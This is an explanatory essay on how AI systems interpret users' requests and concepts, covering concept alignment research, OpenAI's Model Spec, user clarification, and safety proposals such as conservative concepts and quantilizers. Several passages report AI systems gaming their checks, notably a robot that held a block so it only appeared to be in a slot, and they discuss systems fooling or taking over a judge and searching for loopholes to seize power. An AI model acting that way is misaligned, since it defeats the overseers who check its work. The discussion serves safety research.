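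Finally, the model may draw the category's boundary in a different place. Suppose a host asks for a vegetarian recipe and gets a risotto with Parmesan, which cheesemakers traditionally make with rennet from calves' stomachs. Many vegetarians eat Parmesan, but strict ones don't. For them the risotto isn't vegetarian at all, whereas the other mismatches produce a poor example of what the user asked for. A strict vegetarian who asked for the recipe herself would probably notice the problem, but a host who eats meat might not, and a strict vegetarian guest might then learn of it only at the table, or never.

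### One note for three kinds of user

The cost of a steep gradient is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that 50% of users who ask for a thank-you note want a formal one, 30% want a brief one and 20% want a playful one. Nothing in the request indicates which, and a user is satisfied only with the kind she wanted. If p_i is the share of users who want kind i and q_i is the probability that the model writes it, the share of satisfied users is

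S = Σ_i p_i q_i.

A model that always writes the formal note satisfies 50% of users. A model that writes each kind of note in the same proportion as users want it satisfies 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, or 38%. The same sum of squares gives the chance that two answers match in the collision ratio. S is a weighted average of the three shares, so no mixture of notes can do better than always writing the most popular kind.

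For a single request, then, a steep gradient works best as long as the model ranks the right item first. The steeper the gradient, the more the result depends on that choice. A model that always wrote the brief note would satisfy only 30%, fewer than the model that varies. In the one-word census, models and people often had different top answers, although what people list first is not necessarily what they would want from a request.

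Concentration does worse when a user asks again. Suppose she rejects the first note and asks for another without explaining why:

| Policy | Satisfied by the first note | Satisfied by the first or second |
|---|---|---|
| Always formal | 50% | 50% |
| Varies independently in users' proportions | 38% | 60% |
| Formal, then brief | 50% | 80% |
| Asks which kind she wants | 100% | – |

The third policy requires the model to get the second choice right as well as the first, so the order further down the gradient starts to matter. A model whose second fruit is mango instead of orange does worse under this policy.

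The same applies to lists. If a user asks for three notes to choose from, three formal ones have a 50% chance of including the right kind, while one of each kind is certain to include it. A couple writing to 40 wedding guests, however, may want every note to be formal, but they don't want the guests to discover that they all got the same one.

Average satisfaction also doesn't show who is dissatisfied. Suppose two people make ten requests each, and one likes playful notes while the other likes formal ones. If the model always writes formally, the first never gets what she wants and the second always does. If the model varies, the first can expect to get what she wants twice and the second five times. Always writing formally satisfies more users overall, but the same people are dissatisfied every time, and they have to state their preference in every request.

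Asking first satisfies everyone, at a cost. If a suitable note is worth V to the user and answering a question costs her c, asking is worth V − c and guessing is worth p_max V, where p_max is the share of users who want the most popular kind. Asking pays if

c < (1 − p_max)V.

With p_max = 0.5, a question is worth asking if its burden on the user is less than half the value of a suitable note. If 90% of users wanted the formal note, the burden would have to be less than a tenth of that value. Christiano describes much the same tradeoff without the numbers. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be.

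### Wrong concepts and wrong values

If a model remembers its users, a mismatch in one request can affect later ones. Suppose a strict vegetarian rejects a risotto because it contains Parmesan. A model that counts Parmesan as vegetarian might wrongly conclude that she dislikes cheese, and miss that she is strict about animal ingredients. Next time, it might suggest a cheese-free stew with Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies.

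Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, put this argument into mathematical form. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works out what someone values from what she does. If R stands for her values and ζ (zeta) for her behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer has to predict what someone with those values would do. Standard methods assume that she plans with a correct picture of the world, T. Rane and colleagues allow for a simplified picture, T̃, which the observer has to infer along with her values:

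P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery, but she can only reach it through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to a fast food restaurant. Suppose an observer initially gives even odds that she prefers the bakery to the restaurant and, independently, even odds that she knows the building is unlocked. Her behaviour rules out only one of the four equally likely possibilities, that she prefers the bakery and knows how to get there. She prefers the restaurant in two of the remaining three, so the observer should now believe this with a probability of two thirds. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked would wrongly be certain that she prefers the restaurant.

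Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring Alice's picture of the world:

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ (γ R_max / (1 − γ)²) × max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here v₁ and v₂ are the total rewards that the observer's plans would earn in the real world with and without considering her picture. R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The last factor measures how far the two pictures disagree about the results of an action, from 0 to 2. The researchers conclude that the potential loss grows rapidly with the disagreement. But if γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20, and the formula already allows a loss of 20 when the disagreement is about 0.22. For larger disagreements, it gives no useful limit. The formula also doesn't show that any loss occurs, only how large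 it could be, so the researchers' simulations are better evidence.

The simulations used mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Some blocks in the way had pale notches that a walker could pass through, but only if she noticed them. In the hardest case, a walker preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the notches, so she reached it in only one of three mazes. An algorithm that accounted for only her values wrongly inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. An algorithm that also accounted for what she had noticed got her preference right.

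One hundred people then watched replays of four walkers and judged what each preferred and whether she knew about the notches. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgments correlated at .970 with the algorithm that considered both values and concepts, and at .757 with the other algorithm.

Those correlations are based on only four scenarios, and the second was not statistically significant. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can take someone else's concepts into account when they know these may differ from their own, but it does not show that they do so unprompted.

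In a later paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. They mention young children who think a tall glass holds more than a wide one containing the same amount of liquid. An adult and a child who disagree about this will find it hard to agree on a fair way to divide juice.

"Shared" seems too strong, though. The observer understands Alice without sharing her picture of the city, and only has to know what it leaves out. Similarly, a parent can pour the juice into two identical glasses. A model can count Parmesan as vegetarian, as many people do, if it knows that this user doesn't. The 2024 paper itself points out that two people can talk about apples without difficulty, even though one may think of a red, sweet apple and the other of a green, tart one. People also adjust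 their concepts to one another as they talk, which a model that answers a single request can't do.

### Inferring intent from context

Current models are strong enough that mismatches may matter less over time. A capable model may not need its defaults to match a user's if it can work out the user's from the context. For example, a request for pancakes that gives quantities in grams and mentions Shrove Tuesday probably isn't about American pancakes. In the study by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini, which reasons before it replies, reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its models, also grants that language models are good at following "do what I mean".

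Context helps only as far as it distinguishes users who want different things. In the thank-you note example, the model might also see whether the recipient is a client or a friend. If 80% of users who want a formal note are writing to a client, along with 50% of those who want a brief one and 10% of those who want a playful one, the best policy is to write formally to clients and playfully to friends. The formal notes satisfy 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all users and the playful ones satisfy 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, for a total of 58%. Knowing the recipient raises success by only eight percentage points, because many users want a brief note whoever it is for.

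A model also has to act on what it infers, and fine-tuning can make models less sensitive to context, as it did with random numbers. Even a very capable model can't detect a preference that nothing in the conversation indicates.

Inference also carries the risk that the model will put its guess in place of the user's decision. OpenAI addressed this in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach.

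In passages from its new Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails its users in the cases they didn't anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines users' control over their own choices. If a user wants to send an angry email that she may regret, the model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her regret as her decision not to send it.

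Mowshowitz reports that the Spec tells models to respond to ambiguous requests by covering all the possibilities where they can, and by seeking clarification or offering a safer alternative where they need to. They should use what they know about a user without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of the request. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant. When she asks for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurants, the message must not mention the pregnancy. The most helpful-sounding message might well give the reason for the change, so a model has to understand what she would want left out as well as included.

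OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. For thank-you notes, this improves on a single house style only if the model can find out what a particular person prefers. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A request that half of users mean one way and half mean another is a difficult case, even if the stakes are low. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

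### Asking the user

Asking the user a question can settle what context leaves open, but only if the question is good. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Li and colleagues from the same year, in which 29% of models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a reply that suited the user less well than a generic one. The calculation for the thank-you notes assumed that asking always leads to the right note. If it does so only with probability s, asking is worthwhile when c < (s − p_max)V. With s = 0.8 and p_max = 0.5, c has to be less than 30% of the value of a suitable note, instead of 50%. If s is below 0.5, asking does harm even when c is zero.

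One difficulty is that most questions are about things the user doesn't care about. In the data Bose and colleagues used, each task had 20 to 30 criteria on which preferences might differ, such as level of detail, but the average user cared about only two to four. Their method considered the 15 most relevant criteria. If a user cares about three of those 15, asking about five at random will miss all three about 26% of the time.

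Bose and colleagues improved on asking random questions by first learning which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples. The method starts with what users in general prefer. It then asks the question whose answer should reveal most about the user's preferences overall, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule, and repeats. After five questions, it predicts the user's preferences on all the criteria, including those it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes a reply to suit them.

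The replies matched users' preferences at a rate of 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward at the end). When two users gave different answers to the same question, the new method changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, while the other model did so at most 28% of the time. The new method needed about 12,000 parameters to choose its questions, while the other model needed 8 billion, so the advantage came from knowing how people's preferences vary rather than from a more powerful model.

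However, the users were simulated, and the tasks were medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems with definite answers. The users' preferences were about how to explain the answer rather than what to produce. Real users may also lose patience, unlike simulated ones. Five questions might be reasonable before explaining how to treat back pain, because a physical therapist and a patient need very different replies. For a thank-you note, answering five questions would take longer than writing the note. Showing a formal draft and a brief one side by side would satisfy 80% of the users in the example without asking them anything.

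## Keeping to typical instances as a safety measure

Someone who dislikes both drafts of a thank-you note can throw them away, but when an AI system acts in the world, its mistakes may be harder to notice or undo. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed that such a system should keep to typical instances of whatever people ask it to make, such as a burrito, their usual example. They developed most of these ideas around 2015 and 2016, with far more capable future systems in mind.

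### Conservative concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, introduces the idea with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, but 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
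| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

An algorithm that looks for the simplest rule will choose the first, which also admits −1 and 9^999. The last rule admits nothing new, so it is useless for making anything. A conservative concept is like the two middle rules, which are fairly simple but admit little beyond the examples.

There is also a statistical reason to prefer narrow rules. If the four positive examples are random draws from the category, they are (9/7)⁴ ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the prime rule as under the rule for odd numbers from 3 to 19. With 20 prime examples, the ratio would be about 150.

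A loose concept does the most damage when a system searches for whatever satisfies it best. Arbital describes an early proposal to train an AI system on examples of smiling faces. A powerful system might then fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, because it could make more of them than real smiles. Ordinary classifiers make this kind of result more likely. *Open-Category Classification* points out that a two-category classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs between its categories, so each category includes many inputs that are nothing like the examples.

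Suppose people show a system five burritos and five other things, then ask for a burrito. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart need not exclude it. Adding a burrito with botulinum as a negative example may not teach the system to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Nobody can think of every poison, but none of the five burritos contains any, so a narrow enough rule would exclude every poisoned burrito. This is the main attraction of the proposal, since few people listing a burrito's features would think to write "not radioactive".

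The rule has to apply to the burrito itself, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. Arbital also recommends conservative planning, which means making the burrito by ordinary means, such as buying and cooking ingredients, instead of building it with nanomachines. If an unusual step seems better, the system can flag it for the user to check.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a similar example with screwdrivers. A system that has seen 10,000 of them should make a fairly average one, even if tiny ones are cheaper. In terms of typicality, they want a screwdriver that people would rate as highly typical, not an ideal in the sense of Voorspoels and colleagues, which has no upper limit. Taylor and colleagues admit that they don't know exactly what makes a concept conservative, or whether the intuitive idea refers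 to a single kind of thing.

### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano suggested making the thing that is most probably a burrito instead of the most burrito-like thing. In the number example, suppose a system gives "all odd numbers" a probability of 50%, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" 30%, and "primes from 3 to 19" 20%. Then 7 certainly belongs to the category, 9 has an 80% chance of belonging, and 21 has a 50% chance. A system that picks the most probable member will choose 7 or another prime in the range, without any special preference for narrow concepts.

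Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended conservative concepts, replied that this depends on which hypotheses the system considers. If it considers only "all odd numbers", 7 and 21 are equally good. In his own example, a system is given fresh burritos as positive examples and stale ones as negative examples. It might then make something fresher than any real burrito, unless one of its hypotheses is that a burrito can be too fresh. He granted that considering enough hypotheses might amount to conservatism in practice.

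Christiano (2016) also doubted that conservatism needed separate work. He felt hopeless about relying on a system to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intended. But a burrito can instead be defined as whatever some real process for identifying burritos would accept, given enough time. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded by that process can learn it and make things that definitely qualify, so ordinary training would produce the cautious behaviour by itself.

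Yudkowsky thought the first case looked easier than the second, because a perfect test for burritos would have to detect every poison. He also asked whether the second case assumed a judge that the system could neither take over nor fool with a poison unknown to its builders. Another participant described a small real example in which a robot learned to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then held the block where it only appeared on camera to be in the slot. Giving the robot data on its joint positions fixed the problem.

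Christiano answered that the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If the judge checks 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times the maker's resources on each one and increase total resource use by only half. It could also examine plans before the system acts on them, and look at the computation that produced them. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

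Everyday use of language models favours Christiano's view. A chatbot asked for a burrito recipe gives an ordinary one, although nobody built a conservative concept into it. But Yudkowsky was worried about systems that search hard for an object that a judge will accept, and a chatbot writing a recipe is not doing that.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes part of this idea precise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarizes her paper in an announcement titled *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they should serve its goal and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to the original weights. With q = 1 it just imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer,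 which always takes the best action it can find.

Let h(a) be the probability of action a under the human-like distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction q can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so

P(a) ≤ h(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

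Σ_a P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a h(a) c(a).

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 burritos made in the human way causes a disaster, and q = 0.1. A quantilizer's risk is then at most 1 in 1,000. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous burrito is in the top tenth, for example because a poison improves the taste. With q = 0.0001, the limit is 1, which gives no protection. The bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows what the disasters are.

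Sampling from a language model can give much the same guarantee. If someone samples ten replies and sends the best, the chance that it is disastrous is at most ten times the chance for a single reply, because at least one of the ten would have to be disastrous. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places quantilizers in a family of methods that trade a high score against distance from a starting distribution. The penalty in preference training also belongs to this family, but it gives weaker protection against rare disasters. For example, a disastrous reply might have a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. If that reply received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, the formula for preference training would raise its probability to about 69%. If the others received 0.9, its probability would rise only to about 1 in 3,700. Unlike the quantilizer's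 bound, this protection therefore depends on how well ordinary replies score.

The bound protects less well over many decisions. A system that makes 1,000 burritos, each with an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for the human method. The risk can grow even more when a disaster depends on several choices together. Suppose a plan has four steps and causes a disaster only if the choice at every step comes from the top tenth. Someone choosing at random from the human-like distribution would do this once in 10,000 plans. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 would do it every time. Quantilizing whole plans would keep the risk at 1 in 1,000, but the system would have to compare whole plans in advance. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly, along with cases where ordinary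 actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

The guarantee also assumes that the human-like distribution is safe. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, suggests this is likely because people who specify a goal may forget some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten, but asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk. Lowering q may keep improving results until the system suddenly fails. Taylor and colleagues see the main difficulty as finding a distribution that is safe to sample from but whose top 1% usually solves the task. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

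### Where typicality and safety come apart

Both proposals depend on models judging typicality much as people do, and models' first choices often differ from people's. For safety, though, a model's ranking of the least typical items matters more than its ranking of the most typical ones. Suppose people and a model rank 60 burritos identically, except that people put a poisoned one last and the model puts it thirtieth. The rank correlation is still .97. If people make a dangerous burrito once in 10,000 times but the model's version of the human distribution gives it a probability of 1 in 100, the risk with q = 0.1 could be 1 in 10. None of the typicality studies tested whether models rank dangerous items low enough.

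A system can also learn features of its examples that don't matter. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher (not the Armstrong of the odd-number experiments), described such a case in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017). While a system is learning what burritos are like, radiation from space makes all food slightly more radioactive. The radiation has faded by the time the system makes its own burritos, so ordinary ones now look unnatural to it. A burrito full of nanomachines that restore the usual proportion of radioactive carbon might look more natural. Armstrong admits that the story is contrived, but simpler examples are easy to find. The out-of-office replies in a training set all give dates that have passed, which a good new reply must not do.

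A system that treats every such difference as dangerous could do almost nothing. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor warns that a system might be unable to act because any new way of making burritos produces burritos that were improbable before. She had no clear way to tell safe departures from unsafe ones. Theorists still study learning from positive examples alone. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that see only members of a category but must also classify non-members correctly.

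Even a model that matched human typicality judgments perfectly would rate some harmful instances as typical. Arbital gives the example of a conservative system that makes people smile by giving them heroin, because heroin is an existing drug and a newly invented one would be unusual. A typical phishing email is harmful because it is a good example of its category. Other typical instances are only mediocre, like a packing list without blister plasters. A quantilizer is limited to lists that someone might write, but it can choose a better one if some people pack plasters and its goal rewards including them.

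Some users need an atypical result. A playful thank-you note is a small departure from the norm, while a new treatment for a disease may be a large one. A system can propose unusual steps and flag them for review without carrying them out, but the person checking a flagged step may not understand it well enough to judge whether it is safe.

A system can also exploit the measure of typicality itself. According to a reply in the comments below Taylor's post, the single most probable burrito under almost any distribution learned from real ones would be a small, cold, crystalline object. The enormous number of atoms in a real burrito can be arranged in many slightly different ways, so each exact arrangement is very improbable, while a crystal has far fewer possible arrangements. A random draw from the same distribution would almost certainly look like a burrito. Quantilizers avoid this problem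 because they sample, but it is a good reason not to tell a powerful system to maximize typicality.

Arbital accepts that strong optimization could find loopholes in a conservative concept too. One suggested fix is to treat something as unusual if it is the only conservative instance with some special property the system is looking for. A burrito with typical ingredients would fail this test if it were the only such burrito that earned a huge reward. But any planned object is special in at least one way, since it is the one the system planned.

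### When old examples stop settling the case

A system with conservative concepts stays near its examples, but changes in the world can make that impossible. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses how a system could extend its concepts to such cases. In his toy example, a system learns from pictures with the word "happy" written on those of smiling people and "sad" on those of unsmiling people. The system then gains the ability to change the text. Because smiles and the word "happy" always appeared together, the system can't determine from the examples which one was the goal.

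Armstrong wants the system to detect when features no longer occur together and to generate several candidate meanings. A smiling face labelled "happy" counts as happy whether the meaning is based on the expression or the label. For a frowning face labelled "happy", the system needs more information, perhaps from the user. This approach combines well with conservatism. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances, which in the number example would include 7 but not 9.

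The hard part is deciding which candidates to consider. Armstrong also describes images with one handwritten digit above another, labelled "zero" if both are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds of curves. If many unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the system can learn that the two digits vary separately and are worth distinguishing. Similarly, many new out-of-office replies with different dates but the same kind of content would suggest that the date can change.

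Some extensions are easy. A car in a new colour, for example, is still a car. Others have several reasonable answers, as when the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. AXRP quotes Armstrong as saying that no theory shows that extrapolating human values must succeed or must fail, and that its difficulty will be more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

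### How human-like the concepts must be

In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim argues that alignment would be easier, though not easy, if machines and people had exactly the same concepts. Unexpected behaviour is likely to come from concepts that only the machine has. Her example is a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo. Players can explain the move in hindsight but find it hard to generalize. Such concepts can therefore make a system useful as well as surprising.

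Joe Carlsmith argues that safety may not require such a close match. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that AI systems will have strange, inhuman motives and that these will cause catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may well be strange, but he distinguishes between recognising pictures of cats and creating the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly inhuman concept of a cat may be good enough for the first task and go badly wrong in the second, where the system searches for the picture that best fits its concept.

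Carlsmith imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second system could still behave safely if the two concepts agree in the cases it meets. People's own concepts of honesty also differ, usually without causing much trouble. He thinks safety depends mainly on concepts that filter out options. For example, an honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, without looking for the most honest act.

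This supports using typicality to rule out options rather than as a goal. Asking whether a recipe is close enough to ordinary burritos relies less on the concept being exact than asking for the most typical burrito. But a filter can still fail if the system searches hard among the options that pass it. If a filter wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in a million, and a system considers ten million dangerous plans, about ten will get through. If those ten also score highest on the system's goal, it will choose one of them. Picking at random from a larger set of acceptable plans would reduce this risk, for the same reason that quantilizers do.

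Carlsmith recognises this problem, which safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour": a system forbidden to lie could look for a harmful plan that technically involves no lies. He replies that the danger is greatest when a system has many easy ways to seize power, and that people can limit those options as well as shape its motives. He also says that nobody has yet made a good case that small errors in the concepts behind safe behaviour would usually be catastrophic. This leaves the question open, and he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands.
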